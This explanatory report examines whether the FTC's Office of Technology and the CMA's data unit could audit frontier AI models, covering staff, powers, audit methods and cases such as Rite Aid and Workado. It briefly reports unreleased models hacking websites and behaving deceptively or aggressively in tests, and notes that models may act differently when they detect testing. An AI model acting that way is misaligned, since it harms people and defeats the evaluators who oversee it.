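# Technology units inside the FTC and the UK Competition and Markets Authority in 2023

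## The two regulators and what examining a frontier model requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the United Kingdom enforce competition and consumer law. Both employ technologists, who are hired for technical rather than legal or economic skill. The FTC announced a central team of technologists, the Office of Technology (OT), on 17 February 2023, after its commissioners voted 4–0 to create it. The CMA already had a data, technology and analytics (DaTA) unit, and in the same year it reviewed the market for the large AI models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Could either unit examine one of those models itself, or only the market position, conduct and advertising claims of the company behind it?

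The question arose because the products spread much faster than governments hired staff. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day, according to a note by the bank UBS reported by Hu (2023) in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, doubted that this growth was a record but still considered it an outlier.

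Neither country then had a public body built to test such models. The British government first announced a taskforce for this purpose in April 2023, with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its parent department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had employed one frontier AI researcher when the taskforce's chair arrived in June. The taskforce's second progress report still described it as building "the first team inside a G7 government" able to evaluate the risks of these models. If that is right, the United States had no such team either. In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a body to evaluate the most advanced models, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and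 Standards for Super Intelligence. For most of 2023, then, the FTC and the CMA were among the few public bodies in either country that had both technical staff and the legal power to make a technology company answer questions.

Three years later, the FTC is using that power on the leading developers. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concern possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). But the incidents concern what models did. In several, according to Curi, unreleased models hacked websites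 or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.

### What each agency is for

The FTC's main powers come from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and "unfair methods of competition". According to the FTC (2025), conduct is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for children, when it isn't, risks a deception case. Unfairness has a separate three-part test, which starts with substantial injury to consumers. The ban on unfair methods of competition covers any conduct that would violate the two main antitrust statutes, the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, including acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

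The FTC may go to court when it has "reason to believe" that someone is violating the law or is about to. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the government and wait before they close the deal. But the FTC Act has no such waiting period for a new product, so a developer can release a model without first showing it to the FTC.

The CMA describes its mission as making markets work well for consumers, businesses and the economy. Its tools are similar to the FTC's but arranged differently. Hayter (2023), then senior director of the CMA's Digital Markets Unit, listed them in a letter to a House of Lords committee: merger control, enforcement against anti-competitive agreements and abuse of dominance, market studies and investigations, and enforcement of consumer law. In a merger case, the CMA can block the deal or impose remedies. In a market study, it examines a whole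 market for competition or consumer problems without having to accuse any one firm. It took a similar approach to AI in 2023. A bill then before Parliament would give it further powers over a handful of very large digital firms; this became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act).

Neither description mentions dangerous capabilities, loss of control or the other hazards that AI safety researchers study. Those hazards could still fall within the regulators' remits, because broad words like "unfair" can cover new products.

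### Models, tests and legal demands

Hayter, following the CMA's review, defines a foundation model as a machine-learning model that developers train on very large datasets and can then adapt to many different uses. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

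A model evaluation is a structured test, run on the model itself, of what the model can do or tends to do. A regulator may find it useful to read a company's account of its own evaluations, but that isn't an evaluation. To learn whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, a tester gives it as much help as possible and counts its best attempts. To learn whether it tends to mislead users, the tester gives it ordinary requests and counts how often it misleads. Britain's AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor, has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and its subjects include cyber, chemistry and biology.

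Many evaluations need only access to a model's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program communicates with another. A tester with API access can send the model thousands of inputs and collect the outputs. The tester cannot see the model's internals, chiefly its weights, which are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds.

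When the FTC investigates a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), which requires the recipient to provide documents, testimony, written answers or physical things. The recipient can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce it.

A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to file a report or written answers about its business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC can use these orders to study a market without alleging wrongdoing. A company that fails to comply owes a daily penalty after a thirty-day grace period.

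### Three levels of audit, on one chatbot

Examining a model can mean anything from reading a policy to inspecting the system's inner workings. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the joint body of four UK regulators: the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. Its paper *Auditing algorithms* (2022) divides audits into governance, empirical and technical ones. The paper predates ChatGPT and deals with simpler systems, such as facial recognition and product rankings, but its categories fit frontier models fairly well. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to teenagers and promises that it will not give advice on extreme dieting.

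In a governance audit, the regulator reads the company's safety policy and checks whether staff followed it. For example, the regulator may ask whether the policy defines extreme dieting, who can delay a release and whether anyone ever has, and whether a person reviews the conversations that users report. The audit can expose a company that promised safeguards and never built them, but it cannot show how the chatbot responds to a fourteen-year-old, since a company can follow a careful policy exactly and still release a model that gives harmful responses.

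In an empirical audit, the regulator sends the chatbot 1,000 prompts like those a teenager might write and scores the answers. It can send them through an API, or it can pose as a customer using accounts created for the audit, a method the DRCF calls mystery shopping. If 40 answers contain the forbidden advice, the regulator has direct evidence that the promise is false.

An examiner learns less from a test that finds no failures. If all 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence, and only if the prompts resemble what real users write). With 13 million visitors a day, each asking one such question, that could mean up to 39,000 bad answers daily. The DRCF notes that nobody can test all possible inputs, and that earlier performance figures may no longer hold once a company retrains a model. An empirical audit also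 doesn't usually reveal why a system fails.

To find out why, the regulator needs a technical audit, in which it examines the training data, code and methods. It might check whether the data included pro-anorexia forums, or whether training rewarded the model for pleasing users, even those who wanted to starve themselves. The DRCF also lists developer interviews and stress tests on the model among its techniques. Technical audits are the part of the DRCF's scheme that fits foundation models least well. Someone reading a ranking algorithm's source code may find the line that favours the company's own products, but a language model's code has no line about dieting, because the behaviour comes from the weights. Researchers can only partly interpret those weights, so a technical audit of a frontier model is closer to a research project than to an inspection.

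Most model evaluations are empirical audits under these definitions. They start to become technical audits when the tester retrains the model to bring out hidden abilities or studies its internals while it runs.

### Five requirements

The chatbot example shows that a regulator needs five things to audit a model: skilled people, access, legal power to test, computing capacity, and a mandate that covers the risk. How much it needs of the first four depends on the level of audit. The table leaves out the mandate, which matters equally at every level.

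| | Governance audit | Empirical audit | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Staff who can find the gaps in a safety policy | Staff who can design prompts and score answers | Machine-learning researchers and engineers |
| Access | Internal documents | The public product or an API | Training data, code and weights |
| Legal power | To compel documents and answers | To run tests or order the company to run them, where the product isn't open to all | To inspect the internals, unless the company consents |
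| Computing | Office computers | Little, because the company's servers run the model | A cluster of specialised processors, if the regulator runs the model |

A technologist who has spent years on advertising data or app design can read a privacy policy critically and write sensible prompts about dieting. Testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen takes a biologist and someone who knows how to draw out a model's abilities. A headcount of a regulator's "technical staff" therefore may not show whether it can run such a test. Hayter told the Lords committee that the CMA had continuing trouble attracting and keeping people with AI, machine-learning and engineering skills, because private firms wanted the same people.

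There are different levels of access to a model, and the easiest to get may be the least useful. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot. The CMA found it harder to get access to systems whose API a firm had built only for internal use, or to get an adequate description of training data. This is close to the central problem in the 2026 incidents, because a regulator with an ordinary customer account cannot access an unreleased model.

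Legal power is partly a way of getting access, and a regulator can do without it when a company cooperates. The Frontier AI Taskforce relied on promises of deep access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But a company that gives access voluntarily can also set the terms, and one under investigation has reason to set them tightly. Compelling a company to provide information also differs from compelling it to run a test. A regulator that demands documents or written answers can get only what the company has already written down or what its staff know. If nobody at the company has run the 1,000 dieting prompts, someone must run them before there are any results to hand over. In 2023 the CMA could not, by Hayter's account, order a business to put chosen prompts into its AI system and supply the outputs.

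A regulator that only tests finished products does not need a supercomputer, because a laptop can send 1,000 prompts. Running a large model independently of its developer takes far more computing capacity. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres in 2023. Retraining the model or recording its internal activity requires more. The British taskforce wanted computing for this kind of work, and it supported the building of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that Computer Weekly described as one of the most powerful planned in Europe.

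An agency's mandate determines which findings it can act on. If the dieting chatbot breaks its maker's promise, the FTC has a deception case to investigate and the CMA has a possible breach of consumer law. If the same model gives competent help to someone attacking a power grid, and the company never promised that it wouldn't, the finding may be far more alarming, but it is much less clear that either agency could act on it or justify spending money to look for it. The mandate also influences what kind of evidence an agency seeks. When asked about auditing language models, Hayter said the CMA would probably need to review the policies, disclosures and terms under which firms deploy them, "rather than just the models themselves".

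## Staff, equipment and casework of the FTC's Office of Technology

In the 1930s, when the FTC received complaints about a misleading radio advertisement, its staff requested the advertising copy, a sample of the product and its formula. They then consulted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration for a scientific opinion. Stephanie Nguyen, the first head of the OT, described this practice in *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, her post announcing the office. She argued that the agency could no longer look for experts case by case, because technology now came up in too many of its cases. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of a sample and a formula would be the model and its weights, and the FTC would need people who could test them.

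### Technologists before 2023

Before the Office of Technology was created, the FTC's technologists worked in separate divisions. Some were in the consumer protection bureau, in either the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection or the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which the agency set up in 2015. Others worked on antitrust cases in the Technology Enforcement Division. The whole agency had nine technologists in 2021, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*.

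The office's staff might read a company's code or tell a lawyer whether a claim in a draft complaint was technically sound. One of them, Lerone Banks, led technical investigations into privacy and data security. He claimed on his LinkedIn profile to have worked on "every significant technical matter" in the consumer protection bureau, including investigations of Apple, Google, Facebook and Zoom.

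Jessica Rich, who used to run the bureau, told Digiday that a technologist's job could be lonely because everyone took their questions to the same person. Technologists tended to leave because the FTC couldn't match industry salaries and offered them no career path. Its chief technologist, Erie Meyer, joined in June 2021 and left within months. The agency could also borrow specialists for up to two years while their employers kept paying them, which saved money but did little to build a permanent team.

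Privacy regulators in Europe had more technical staff than the FTC. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 99 technology specialists in Germany's data protection authorities, 30 each in France's and Spain's, and 28 in Ireland's. Those bodies deal only with data protection, while the FTC's nine specialists also covered antitrust.

### The launch and the recruits

The OT brought technologists into a central team under the chief technology officer, who could assign them to cases in either bureau. Nguyen had been acting chief technology officer for a year before her formal appointment in October 2022, according to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*. She came from the U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology team, and had been a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her research included deceptive interface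 design, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel.

Officials told the Washington Post that the FTC would add roughly a dozen technologists to its existing 10, as quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Launches New Office to Investigate Tech Companies, Seeks Tech Researchers*. Nguyen gave about the same number of hires in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. The agency would then have about 22 technologists, some of whom would stay in the bureaus. That is just under 2 percent of its 1,217 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal year 2023. The FTC seems never to have published a headcount for the OT, so it is unclear whether it filled all the new posts.

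The FTC gave the office three tasks. The first, which Nguyen made the priority, was to support investigations and court cases by helping to choose investigative techniques, analyse the data that companies handed over and design remedies. The second was to advise on policy and research, including studies that use 6(b) orders. The third was to follow new technologies and markets through workshops and research conferences.

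She wanted experts in data security, software engineering, data science, digital markets, artificial intelligence, machine learning and user interface design. By January 2025, the FTC also listed privacy engineers and investigative journalists among the OT's staff.

Journalists can be a reasonable choice of staff. Nguyen said in Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023) that she was looking for people who could find the key facts in dense documents and explain complex information to non-experts. A governance audit, which checks a company's policies and records, depends heavily on both skills.

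The interview appeared on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. When asked about chatbots, Nguyen talked about fraud, deepfakes, discrimination by algorithms, and firms that use testing and tracking to manipulate customers. These are harms that people and companies cause with AI, and they fit the FTC's mandate well. She didn't mention testing what the most capable models could do.

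A year later, 24 competition authorities signed a joint statement on technical capacity. It grew out of a forum that the FTC hosted in Washington on 25 and 26 March 2024 for members of the International Competition Network, an association of competition agencies. The signatories on the FTC's list include the CMA, the European Commission's competition department and the antitrust division of the U.S. Department of Justice. They called for hiring in software and hardware engineering, product design, data science, user research, advertising technology and machine learning. They argued that agencies with such staff could detect unlawful conduct before it spread or before one firm took over a market. In this case the FTC did credit the OT, naming Nguyen and two of her colleagues among the lead staff.

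### How a technologist works on a case

Technologists can affect a case before the FTC has any evidence. Nguyen told Marketplace that her staff helped draft the specifications, or numbered requests, in civil investigative demands and then helped the attorneys understand the answers. She gave the example of a company that sets prices by algorithm.

Suppose a lawyer suspects that a retailer's software charges some customers more than others. A request for "all documents about pricing" may bring in thousands of emails and slides without showing how the software sets prices. A technologist would ask for the algorithm's inputs, variables and parameters, and perhaps for a month of the prices it produced. With those, staff can check whether a customer's postcode or browsing history changes the price. The lawyer can base an allegation on the result, and the technologist can help write an order that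 the company cannot evade through superficial changes to its code.

After leaving government, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2025) wrote *Working with Technologists*, which recommends much the same process to state regulators, from early scoping of a case to settlement. In an accompanying template, Georgetown Law (2025) advises agencies to also put technologists in leadership posts so they can influence which cases an agency brings.

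### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what staff can learn about an AI system from its records. From about 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people. It gave each comparison a confidence score and sent an alert to employees' phones if the score passed a threshold. Most database entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

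The legal question was whether Rite Aid had taken reasonable measures to prevent harm to its customers. To answer it, the FTC had to find out whether the alerts were often wrong, but Rite Aid had generally not recorded whether they were correct. Employees did note thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, and the FTC (2023) also used the times and places of the alerts as evidence.

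In the same eight months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person's picture. For more than 2,000 alerts, the same picture set off another alert so far away and so close in time that one person could not plausibly have caused both. One picture from a Los Angeles store set off more than 30 alerts in New York City and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. Another picture set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days.

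An analyst can do this work without using the facial recognition software, because a spreadsheet with the picture's number, the store and the time of each alert is enough. But the method catches only errors that involve distance. If the system confused two people who lived near the same store, their alerts would look normal. The FTC could therefore show that there were thousands of likely errors, but it could not use this method to calculate the system's overall error rate.

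The evidence on race and gender was also indirect. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The same was true of alerts for people with typically feminine names, compared with typically masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. A direct test would have been an empirical audit, in which the FTC ran its own photographs of known people from each group through the software and counted the false matches. The agency would have needed the software to do this.

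The FTC could bring the case without proving a particular error rate because it accused Rite Aid of carelessness. Ordinary documents helped support that accusation. Rite Aid's contract with its first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for the system's accuracy, and Rite Aid had not asked the vendor for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme identified only one risk: "media attention and customer acceptance".

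The FTC filed its complaint in December 2023, together with a proposed settlement. According to the FTC, the settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. An FTC guide for businesses explained that if Rite Aid later adopted another automated biometric system, it would need proof of accuracy before using it and would have to shut it down if errors put customers at risk. Writing these fairly technical remedies required an understanding of the system.

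It is unclear whether that person worked in the OT. The FTC named five attorneys from the consumer protection bureau and no technologists. In January 2025 the FTC included the Rite Aid ban in a list of its advances in technology work since 2021, but it credited the list to staff across the agency, including technologists, investigators, attorneys, economists and analysts.

### Workado's AI detector

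Workado, a small Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the tool's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use.

The students trained the model to detect machine-written academic text, using research abstracts written half by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado offered it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and claimed that it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but did no testing of its own on such text. Its 98.3 percent figure came from the students' results on academic text.

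The students had also published results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and it recognised AI writing only 53.2 percent of the time.

The FTC has sometimes confused those two figures. When it announced the settlement in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent", and a senior official compared the tool to a coin toss. But 53.2 percent is the detection rate, the share of AI texts that the model correctly identified. Accuracy also includes the human texts that it correctly identified. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96 percent of the human texts, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would correctly identify only half of them.

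The difference matters because the complaint opens with the harm to a student falsely accused of cheating. That harm comes from mistakes on human writing, which the 53 percent figure doesn't measure. The FTC's case is still strong, because 74.5 percent is far below 98.3 percent and a company needs evidence for a claim when it makes it. The final order bars Workado from making effectiveness claims without competent and reliable evidence. The company also had to notify customers and send the FTC compliance reports.

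The complaint relies on the students' tests, whose published figures were enough for a deception case, and doesn't mention any tests by the FTC. The agency could easily have run one, since Workado let anyone use the detector for free, within limits. An investigator would have needed only a browser and a reliable set of texts. On 100 everyday texts, half of them written by AI, the tool should make about two mistakes at the advertised accuracy and about 25 at 74.5 percent, so even a test that small would have shown that the claim was false.

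Again, the FTC credited a staff attorney, in its Northwest regional office, and did not mention the OT.

### Other claims about AI, and what the skills are good for

Rite Aid and Workado were two of a larger group of cases. In 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against deceptive claims and schemes involving AI. The FTC counts among its targets DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", the writing tool Rytr, a more contested case, and Ascend Ecom, which promised that its AI-powered tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. Ascend agreed to a $25 million judgment, partly suspended because it could not pay, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Bank records will show whether customers made money, so no technologist needs to test a model to settle that sort of claim.

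Other claims depend on how a system behaves. The FTC alleged that NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, falsely said that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying. An investigator can check a claim like this with an empirical audit, by sending the app abusive messages and counting how many get through.

Some of these skills would carry over to frontier models. Someone who can find false matches in Rite Aid's alerts could probably also search an AI agent's logs for actions nobody asked it to take. That would be useful in the FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the agency has demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi. The Workado case required a different skill, noticing that a company had tested its product on one kind of input and sold it for another. Many of the test results that AI developers publish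 deserve the same scrutiny. A model that refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests in short English conversations may do much worse in long ones or in other languages.

Neither case required staff to find the limits of what a system could do. Workado's detector sorted text into two categories, and Rite Aid's software compared faces. A frontier model can write software, plan a series of actions and use tools, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The FTC's published cases contain no evidence that its staff have experience drawing out such a model's full abilities, though a few recruits may have had it when they joined.

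### Equipment and money

In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), sent to Congress less than a month after it announced the OT, the FTC requested $590 million, up from $430 million, and 310 additional posts. The Bureau of Competition would get 106 of these and the Bureau of Consumer Protection 62, with smaller numbers for economists, policy staff, lawyers and press officers, down to two for the privacy office. The itemised posts add up to 307, and none is for the OT.

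The timing may explain this, because agencies prepare their budgets months in advance. Both bureaus also asked for staff to help them understand "quickly evolving technological issues", and some of those posts could have gone to technologists. Congress didn't provide the money. The FTC received $425.7 million for 2024, slightly less than the year before, although its staff still grew to 1,292.

In the same request, the FTC sought upgrades and new equipment for a "Tech Lab", which came under the consumer protection bureau rather than the OT. The money was part of a $5 million item that also covered expert witnesses, translation and security work on the FTC's consumer complaint database, so the lab's share was probably modest. By comparison, the FTC requested $15 million for expert witnesses in competition cases alone.

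The FTC might have needed only a modest sum to buy enough hardware to run a large model. The thirteen processors needed to hold a model with 500 billion weights would have cost about $400,000 in 2023, at roughly $30,000 each, excluding servers and engineers. But a developer would still have had to hand over the weights, and the FTC would have had to protect them from theft.

For fiscal year 2025, the FTC asked to enlarge its Office of Technology. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the agency planned to hire software engineers, interface designers and technology researchers and to rely less on outside consultants. Congress held the FTC's budget at $425.7 million.

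The FTC made its next budget request in May 2025, under a new administration. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the agency asked for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff, 15 percent fewer than it had employed on 20 January. It also said that its on-site computing capacity was "insufficient to meet the needs of current law enforcement investigations" and court cases, and that the amount of data was growing by 15 percent a year. It requested $3.2 million to move data storage and analysis to the cloud.

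This was a request for help with evidence. When a company answers a demand with millions of emails and log entries, the FTC has to store and search them. Cases like Rite Aid would benefit directly. The move could also make it easier to test AI models, because cloud companies rent out the processors that run them, but the FTC did not give that as a reason. Mark Gray, the FTC's chief information, data and AI officer, is responsible for the agency's computing and AI strategy, rather than the OT, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Mark Gray*.

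### The office since January 2025

Nguyen's team said goodbye in January 2025 in a post on the FTC's technology blog. The post called the OT a first in the agency's 110-year history and thanked its staff for turning "meager scraps into a banquet". In February the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replaced Nguyen with Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025) reports that Denton graduated from university in 2021.

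The appointment fit the priorities of Ferguson, an outspoken critic of the large technology companies. Axios' *Big Tech is "on notice" with FTC's hires* quotes an essay in which Denton accused those companies of exploiting weak antitrust enforcement to "kill competition". Denton's background was in policy and Nguyen's was largely in design. Neither had made a career of building or testing large AI models, though the head of the office can hire people who have.

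In early 2025 the FTC dismissed about a dozen employees. Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* lists the OT as one of four parts of the agency that lost people, but does not give a number for each. The OT may have had fewer than 22 members, so even two or three departures could remove most of its expertise in a field such as machine learning.

Congress then gave the agency the $383.6 million it had requested for 2026. In April 2026 the FTC requested $426.7 million and 1,183 staff for 2027. Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. He may want technologists too, but he did not mention them.

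The OT still exists, and the FTC lists it in the 2027 request among the offices that support the three bureaus. In testimony to a Senate committee, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out its work but did not include the OT. This is weak evidence of a demotion, since the list also leaves out the general counsel's office. The FTC's technology blog is a clearer sign of change. In May 2026, its newest entry was still the farewell from January 2025. Under Nguyen, the staff had used the blog to explain subjects such as data security and open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

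Denton no longer runs the office, and the FTC now lists Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. The office's page lists the same three tasks as in 2023 and similar specialisms, including AI and machine learning, but not the number of staff. If the office still works as Nguyen described, its technologists would have helped write the demands that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October 2026, and would help the lawyers read the answers.

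## Staff, tools and record of the CMA's data, technology and analytics unit

The CMA announced its plan for a team of data scientists in November 2017, more than five years before the FTC created the OT. Its chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, explained that the agency was doing much more work on digital businesses than five years earlier, according to The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017). The CMA chose Stefan Hunt to lead the team and expected him to manage about 10 people. His staff at the Financial Conduct Authority had used data on individual borrowers to help set a price cap on payday loans.

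The CMA (2018) advertised the new unit's first posts for staff who would use machine learning to improve the agency's own work and use its legal powers to find out what companies' algorithms were doing. The CMA was hiring people to examine algorithms four years before ChatGPT was released, although most of its cases would concern systems that rank products, detect fake reviews or target advertisements.

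The DaTA unit launched in February 2019. In May, the CMA (2019) reported that it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months. The unit had almost 50 staff by June 2022, according to *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (Hunt, 2022). They included behavioural scientists, who study how the design of a website or app influences its users, and specialists who recover evidence from phones and computers.

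Hunt had assumed that his data scientists would want to join investigations of companies like Google and Facebook. Most preferred to write code, so he created a separate technology insight team for people who also enjoyed the arguments in a case. Some of the team's members had a background in law, economics or technology policy.

The CMA's Digital Markets Unit (DMU), where Hayter worked, was preparing to enforce the special rules for very large digital firms that became part of the DMCC Act, while the DaTA unit lent specialists to the whole agency. The two units shared horizon scanning, or watching for new technologies that might cause problems. The technology insight team chose and researched the technologies, and the DMU then led discussions with outsiders and any formal study. By June 2022 they had researched cloud computing, privacy-enhancing technologies, internet-connected home devices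 and the metaverse. Hunt did not mention language models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later.

### The staff in October 2023

Hayter gave the House of Lords committee a count of the DaTA unit's technical staff on 9 October 2023. He used "technologists" more narrowly than usual, to mean people who did research and gave advice but were not data scientists or engineers.

| Group | In post | Further posts with funding | Main work |
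|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 9 | 5 | Analysing large datasets, advising on companies' use of AI, building tools |
| Data engineers | 3 | 3 | Supporting the data scientists |
| Technologists | 20 | None mentioned | Technical research, policy advice, horizon scanning |

These 32 people outnumbered the roughly 22 technologists the FTC hoped to have after its 2023 recruitment. But only 12 were data scientists or engineers, and the CMA had money for eight more. The unit also seems to have had fewer data scientists than in May 2019, though the CMA may have changed how it used the job title.

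None of them specialised in AI governance, which Hayter took to mean dealing with AI-related harms within the CMA's remit. The agency formed a team for each project and reassigned its members when the project ended. Six staff from the DaTA unit and the DMU had worked on AI policy over the previous few years, for example by coordinating with other regulators and responding to government proposals. Between two and four people had done the horizon scanning over the previous two years, and AI had featured heavily in their internal briefings. The CMA could also consult nine outside experts on its Digital Experts Panel, who contributed to the 2023 review of foundation models.

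### Data, documents and meetings

The unit's data scientists handled far more information than a lawyer or economist could read. In a study of digital advertising that began in 2019, the CMA wanted to know how much more Google learned from its users' searches than Microsoft's Bing did. It obtained every search made on the two engines in the UK during one week. Because people sometimes type private information such as home addresses, the search terms arrived hashed, meaning a mathematical function had turned each one into a code. The same search always produced the same code, so the analysts could match searches across the two companies without reading them.

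Bing had received fewer than 1 in 100 of the rarest 30 percent of searches on Google, while Google had received over 30 percent of Bing's rare searches. Much of this gap must come from Google's size, since an engine with far more users will see more of its rival's unusual searches. The CMA's point was that this size gives Google an advantage, because a search engine can use the extra data to improve its answers.

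The unit also trained software to process text. Early in the Covid pandemic, the CMA received more than 5,000 consumer complaints a week, and over 15,000 in the busiest week. The data scientists used a neural network to help identify which products people were complaining about, and another machine-learning model to sort the businesses by sector. This gave them practical experience with language-processing models, though they had built or adapted these models themselves, and each did a single narrow task.

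Other tools helped the CMA process companies' internal documents. When the chip company Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a chip designer, the CMA took in over seven million documents. Its older systems could handle only a few hundred thousand. The unit's Evidence Submission Portal checked the format of each file and prepared it for review, so the case team could start reading after one day instead of four. Hunt reported that the unit was also testing software that picked out a document's most representative words and estimated how likely it was to discuss competition. The same tools could help audit an AI developer's governance, where the evidence that managers overruled a safety team may be in one email among millions.

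Hunt thought the unit achieved the most per person by giving expert advice. Its staff wrote many of the CMA's detailed questions to Amazon and Google about how the companies detected fake reviews. The staff had already collected reviews from several websites and searched them for suspicious patterns, partly so they could judge the companies' methods. In some meetings, they recognised immediately that a company's technical explanation was misleading. In an investigation of how Meta used advertising data, a data scientist who had worked in technology firms identified lines of inquiry that the case team would otherwise have missed.

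The unit relied mainly on rented cloud computing. Its platform held over 160 terabytes of data by 2022, and the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model would have taken up less than one percent of that space. As at the FTC, getting the weights from the developer would have been harder than storing them.

### How the unit planned to investigate algorithms

The unit's main guide to this work was *Algorithms*, a CMA research paper from January 2021. It separates methods that any outsider can use from those that need a company's data or code.

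An outsider can collect and compare a system's outputs. The CMA had already recruited consumers as mystery shoppers to see how people used price comparison tools. Investigators can also write software that copies information from thousands of web pages, or create fake users with different browsing histories and check whether a website shows them different prices or adverts. Academics studying Uber's surge pricing imitated its app so they could send Uber chosen queries and record the full replies.

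These methods show what a product does, but it can be hard to tell why. A shopping site may use a customer's location, device and past purchases, and an investigator may not know which of these changed the price. Fake users may also lack a trait of real customers that affects the result.

With a company's cooperation or a legal demand, investigators can start with design documents and the company's own audits, then examine real inputs and outputs. In its case about Google's shopping service, for example, the European Commission analysed 1.7 billion searches and simulated swapping the order of the results to see whether people's clicks would change.

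Investigators with access to the code can read it, check it automatically or run it on test data. The CMA thought that running the code was much more powerful, because complex code is very difficult to read and reading it may not reveal how it behaves with real data. This advice suits foundation models well, since a tester can run one without understanding its weights. For many systems, the CMA thought the best method might be a randomised trial, in which a company gives different versions of the system to randomly chosen groups and compares the results.

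A year before the DRCF, the CMA also warned that an audit can go out of date when a company updates its system. It added that an algorithm may behave differently in a test than in use. It was referring to pricing and similar systems, which react to other businesses and keep learning, but the same problem now affects tests of frontier models.

The CMA wrote fairly confidently in 2021 that its information powers let it require firms to help test their algorithms. Two years later, Hayter described those powers more narrowly, telling the Lords that the CMA could not make a business run prompts chosen by the CMA.

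### The audit record

In the five years to October 2023, the CMA did not audit a large language model. Hayter said that it had completed around ten investigations of "large sociotechnical systems", which he considered comparable to governance and empirical audits. Most were public. The others were internal studies to improve the CMA's understanding, and led to no formal action.

He did not name the ten or claim that any were comparable to a technical audit, but he wrote that the CMA would be "well-equipped" to carry out empirical and technical audits, including of language models. The claim is plausible for empirical audits, since the unit's staff had years of experience in collecting and comparing outputs. It is less well supported for technical audits of language models, because the CMA's published work doesn't include an examination of a large model's weights or training.

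### Testing Google's Privacy Sandbox

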